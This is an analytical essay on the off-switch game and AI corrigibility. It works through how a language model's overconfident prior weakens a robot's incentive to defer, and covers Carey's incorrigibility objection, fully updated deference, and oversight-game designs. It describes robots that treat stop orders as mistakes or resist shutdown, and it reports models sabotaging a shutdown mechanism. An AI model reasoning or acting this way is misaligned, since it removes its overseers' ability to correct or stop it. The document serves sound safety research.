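An assistant with a poor user model does less harm if the user can stop it in time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has a reason to let a human switch it off. The reason comes from the machine's uncertainty about what the human wants, so a language-model prior that understates this uncertainty weakens the reason.

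### Three moves

A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch and yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average. A robot that doesn't wait gets $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$ at best. Let $U^+$ be the size of the gain when the action helps and $U^-$ the size of the loss when it harms, each being zero otherwise. Since $U = U^+ - U^-$, the gain from deferring is

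$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) = \mathbb{E}[U^+] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U^+]-\mathbb{E}[U^-],\,0\big) = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[U^+],\,\mathbb{E}[U^-]\big)$$

Deferring avoids the losses the robot might have caused by acting, or secures the gains it might have missed by switching itself off. The value of deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both help and harm possible. It equals the value of the information gained by asking "Shall I go ahead?" when the answer is free and always right.

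This only works if the human's decision depends on $U$. If the robot models the human as approving with a fixed probability, a shutdown gives it no information about $U$, and waiting is never better than the better of the other two moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot's belief matches the distribution $U$ is drawn from.

The gain from deferring shrinks quickly as the belief narrows. For a normal belief with a mean of 1, the gain is 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 removes about 95 per cent of the gain. A language model's stated ranges can be too narrow, and in the Agentic-Priors tests the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold.

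Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### One action and three priors

Suppose, for illustration, that an action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The expected gain is 1.6 and the expected loss is 2, so switching off is better than acting, and deferring to a rational human is worth 1.6 more than switching off.

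Now let the human err at a rate $\varepsilon$ in both directions, stopping good actions and approving bad ones. Waiting is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[U^+] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[U^-]$, and the robot defers as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(\mathbb{E}[U^+],\,\mathbb{E}[U^-])}{\mathbb{E}[U^+]+\mathbb{E}[U^-]}$$

| Prior for the bad case | Believed value of acting at once | Believed gain from deferring | Defers while the error rate is below |
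|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| 0 (omitted) | 2 | 0 | never strictly prefers to |

If the human errs one time in ten, deferring would earn 1.24 on average. The robot with the prior of 0.01 instead acts at once, because it calculates that waiting would mainly lead the human to stop some good actions by mistake. It expects to earn 1.88 but gets −0.4.

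People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a noisily rational human who behaves this way. This hardly helps here, because even if the human never approves the bad action, the robot with the prior of 0.01 defers only while the human wrongly stops good actions less than 5.1 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

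The same threshold determines whether a robot would obey a stop order if obeying were optional. Suppose the human gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. Under the correct prior, a stop order raises the probability of the bad case from 0.2 to 0.69, and the robot stops. Under the prior of 0.01, the probability rises only to 0.083. The robot still estimates that acting is worth 1.0, so it treats the order as a probable mistake and carries on.

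The robot that omits the bad case is indifferent between acting and waiting when the human is perfectly rational. A designer could tell it to wait whenever the two are tied, which would protect the user even from harms nobody listed. But if the human makes any errors, or if being asked burdens the user at all, the robot will prefer to act.

### Errors that the calculation cannot detect

An assistant calculates the value of information from its own list of intents. If the list omits the user who would be harmed, that user adds nothing to $\mathbb{E}[U^-]$, and the assistant will still conclude that asking is pointless however exactly it calculates. GOOD's ranking test showed that a language model's list can often lack the right answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the user's ability to correct the result afterwards in favour of acting first, but correction comes too late if the loss of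 10 has already happened.

Errors in different parts of the assistant are much less likely to cancel out when one language model does every job, because a single gap in its knowledge can push all the estimates the same way. Errors would cancel if, for example, the prior halved the probability of the bad case and the reward score doubled its severity, which would leave the expected loss at 2.

In the example, suppose the human errs 12 per cent of the time, and the language model gets three numbers wrong, each by a factor of two. It gives the bad case a probability of 0.1, scores it at −5, and puts the human's error rate at 24 per cent. With that probability and score, the robot would defer only to a human who errs less than 22 per cent of the time, so it acts without asking. If any one of the three numbers were corrected, the robot would defer.

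Using a different company's model for each job may not help much, because Zou and Liu found nearly the same errors in two companies' models.

### Carey's objection

The off-switch theorem applies to robots with correct beliefs, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates the problem with a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot values the risky action at $2+52\theta$ instead.

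The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. In one game out of 20, the slip coincides with $\theta=1$ and the result is −50, which adds −2.5 to the average. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so no human strategy can make the average positive. An off switch that the robot can ignore does not change this. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the robot starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9.

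Even hard-coded obedience fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the human can give the shutdown order. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down for no reason. A reward that exactly makes up for what the robot loses by shutting down fails as soon as avoiding the switch brings a small benefit.

A wrong prior can cause the same failure as the reversed sign, and the robot may be unable to detect the error. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot follows orders for a while, then acts on its own judgement only if it could have predicted those orders. In his counterexample, the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It records that it has predicted the human perfectly, then performs the bad action every time.

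A language model could pass such a test in a similar way. If it mistakes a user's peanut allergy for a dislike of peanuts, it will correctly predict that the user refuses satay, pad thai and peanut butter. These correct predictions then support cooking with a little peanut oil, which would hardly bother someone who only dislikes the taste.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether treating a shutdown order as evidence is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey argued. The argument for a feature is that a robot with correct beliefs serves the human at least as well when it can depart from orders as when it must obey them. Both positions are consistent with the mathematics, but they differ on how likely the robot's beliefs are to be correct.

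One could also answer Carey by giving the robot a broader prior that includes the possibility of its own mistakes. He replies that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is intractable. Language models help somewhat because they can easily propose new hypotheses. A designer can also reserve some probability for "something we haven't thought of". In the example, reserving a probability of 0.05 for an unlisted loss of 10 raises the gain from deferring from 0 to 0.5, and the robot then defers to a human who errs up to 21 per cent of the time. But the designer chooses both the 0.05 and the 10, and the language model's information about the user doesn't support either number, so the resulting caution is close to a separate rule.

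Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers can verify. The module should work even when the prior and the reward are wrong, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn about $U$ from them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

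The essay *updated deference* develops this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a machine is unsure which of three goals is right and believes that humans know. It has a reason to let them shut it down, because they would then pursue the right goal. But it could do better by watching them until it knows the goal and then pursuing it more capably than they can. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. A machine that foresees this may resist being shut down now, so that it can act on what it learns later.

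Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its example, a machine intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about the colour, so it has something to learn from people, but it isn't uncertain about whether anyone wants the paperclips.

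*updated deference* accepts that a machine with a good prior could safely stop deferring, since it would end up knowing what people want. But it argues that a prior which reliably led to the right goal would already have solved the whole problem of aligning a superintelligence. Nobody knows how to write such a prior, and the off switch is for cases where the prior leads to a different goal. This objection, like Carey's, is therefore about misspecification, but it adds that further learning doesn't help.

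The essay also considers making the uncertainty permanent. If the machine believed that watching people could never reveal the goal, it would have no reason to think that their decision to shut it down was informed. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the machine averages over it. A machine that can't tell whether people want paperclips or staples could make half of each, and by its own calculation this would probably be better than anything people would do.

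A language model makes the objection more pressing because it can predict the human's answer in advance. In the earlier example of an action worth +2 or −10, with the correct prior, imagine that the assistant can predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether this user would approve. If it predicts approval, the probability of the bad case falls from 0.2 to 0.013, and the assistant will defer only to a human who errs less than 6 per cent of the time. Averaged over both predictions, the gain from consulting the human falls from 1.6 to 0.18.

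That is the right response if the 95 per cent is accurate. The comparisons between simulated and real users give little reason to trust such a figure, especially for groups whom the simulators predict less well. The assistant may also count the same belief twice. If the prediction comes from the same knowledge as the prior, it isn't new evidence, and an assistant that updates on it becomes more certain without having learned anything.

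### When the assistant knows something too

Until now, the human has known everything that matters to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and let the human and the assistant each see something the other can't. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

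| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75, higher than for any other pair of policies. So even with a correct prior and a perfectly rational human, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking.

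Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make the decision alone. An assistant that knows everything its user knows therefore never needs to wait for the user. A language model that could predict everything its user might say would be in this position, which raises the problem of fully updated deference again.

If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, then always deferring is among the best policies. In the file example, the assistant only needs to tell the human the type of code. The human then decides correctly in all four cases, and the average payoff rises to 2. Language models are well suited to this because they can explain what they have found in plain words.

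But partial communication can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one additional message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the human better information can have the same effect. Their results assume that the game lasts one round, the human is rational, answering carries no penalty, and both players know the game's structure. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't always desirable.

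*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this game and guarantees deference by specifying part of the reward directly. The assistant's utilities take account of whether the off switch works, that is, whether waiting and then receiving an "off" ends in shutdown. Deference therefore depends on the designer specifying those utilities correctly, and much less on a prior over what the user wants.

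### Learning from what the human says first

In the original game, the robot's belief is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a first stage in which the human sends the robot a set of choices. For example, a cook repeatedly says which of two amounts of butter is better in a risotto. The robot fits a statistical model of the cook's taste to these answers, then tries a new recipe, keeps the old one or lets the cook decide. The cook has bounded rationality and sometimes picks the worse of two recipes that are almost equally good.

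The main results of the original off-switch game still hold. The robot should always defer to a rational human if it has any uncertainty. If the human can err, the robot must be uncertain for deferring to be best, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it is. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's taste never deferred, while three methods that tracked uncertainty all deferred in some games. An assistant that asks a language model "What does this user want?" and acts on the single answer also keeps only one estimate, like the robot that never deferred.

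If a robot is penalised for sending messages and has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for communicating. REVOIR and similar systems subtract such a penalty.

### Options that people cannot rank

Sometimes people can't say which of two options is better. They may find a cheap flight with a long stopover and an expensive direct one incomparable, and if they have to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a human who has to make such choices looks irrational to the robot. They point out that developers usually collect preference data for chatbots this way, by making people pick the better of two answers.

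Suppose a third of a user's recorded choices are between incomparable options, and the user makes those choices at random. A robot that treats half of them as mistakes will estimate an error rate of about 17 per cent, even if the user never makes a real mistake. In the earlier example, the robot with the correct prior would still defer to this user, but the robot with the prior of 0.01 would not.

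The proposed fix lets people answer that they can't compare the options, and has the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. This assumes that users will recognise incomparable options and say so. It also requires a rule for what the robot does when its own options are incomparable, since comparing expected rewards no longer determines which one to choose.

The same paper proposes giving shutdown orders lexical priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh disobeying one. Part of the motivation is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message. Under lexical priority, obedience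 no longer depends on the prior over what the user wants, but the robot still has to recognise the order.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a layer to a finished AI agent without changing the agent or using a prior over preferences. At each step, the layer decides whether to carry out the agent's proposed action ("play") or defer ("ask"), while the human simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. If the agent plays, the human can't intervene, so safety depends on the agent learning when to ask.

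The guarantee applies when the game is a Markov potential game. Any change in a player's reward that results from changing that player's own policy then equals the change in a shared quantity, the potential $\Phi$. The human's total reward can be written as

$$V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{H}) + W(\pi_{\text{AI}})$$

where $W$ depends only on the agent's policy. If the agent earns more by asking less often, $\Phi$ rises by the same amount. The human then can't be worse off, provided that $W$ doesn't fall when the agent asks less. Overman and Bayati secure this with an "ask-burden" assumption, roughly that deferring has a cost of its own. They treat both conditions as specifications for the designer to meet, by setting the costs and penalties accordingly.

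In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the human learned to oversee there, with no safety violations. The human knew nothing about the task and, when asked, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. Training also reduced safety violations in a more realistic test, with tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Fine-tuned language models with 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human, so this result also relies on simulated users.

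Here the agent defers because of a learned reward rather than uncertainty about the user. It asks near lava because training penalised it for entering lava. Unlisted harms are therefore still a problem, since if nobody counts serving peanuts to an allergic guest as a violation, the agent gets no training signal to ask about it.

### A signal that works from almost any prior

In the block-building example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a robot that expects the human to signal can infer the goal from one move. Their guarantee holds for "action-separable" games, in which every goal has at least one action that a signalling human would choose only for that goal, and the human loses nothing by signalling. The guarantee also assumes that the human is perfectly rational in the limit, that the true goal is on the list of candidate goals, and that both players know the prior.

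The human in this example doesn't need to know the robot's prior. For every prior strictly between 0 and 1, a block at the side signals one shape and a block on top signals the other, so a user could learn this convention alone.

The prior still affects how strongly the robot responds when the human is less than perfectly rational. Under the paper's formulas, with the robot's rationality parameter set to 1, a robot that gives the true shape a prior of 0.2 must model the human with a $\beta$ of about 3 before one block changes its mind. With a prior of 0.01, it needs a $\beta$ of about 270. A person with that $\beta$ would almost never choose an option worth even 0.02 less than the best one, and real people are far less consistent. So a very overconfident prior is still hard to correct in one move, and a prior of zero is still impossible to correct.

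### Can users know a language model's prior?

In the basic off-switch game, the robot's prior has to be correct, but the human doesn't need to know it. A human who sees the proposed action and knows its value can approve or stop it without considering what the robot believes.

Teaching is more demanding because the human's best signal can depend on the robot's prior. In the paperclip example, two staples might have been clear enough with a different prior. Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the prior, but write that this is unlikely to hold in real applications. Garber and colleagues leave the case of unequal priors to future work.

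Even a language model's developers may not know its prior, because the prior isn't stored as a list and changes with the prompt. A regular user can learn from experience what an assistant tends to assume, but that knowledge may be out of date after the next model update.

An explicit Bayesian layer helps because the assistant can show the user its candidate intents and their weights. A user who reads "no food allergies: 99 per cent" before dinner can object immediately, without having to work out how the assistant would interpret a hint. But the list shows only part of the prior. It omits any intents the language model failed to propose, and the user has to notice that they are missing.
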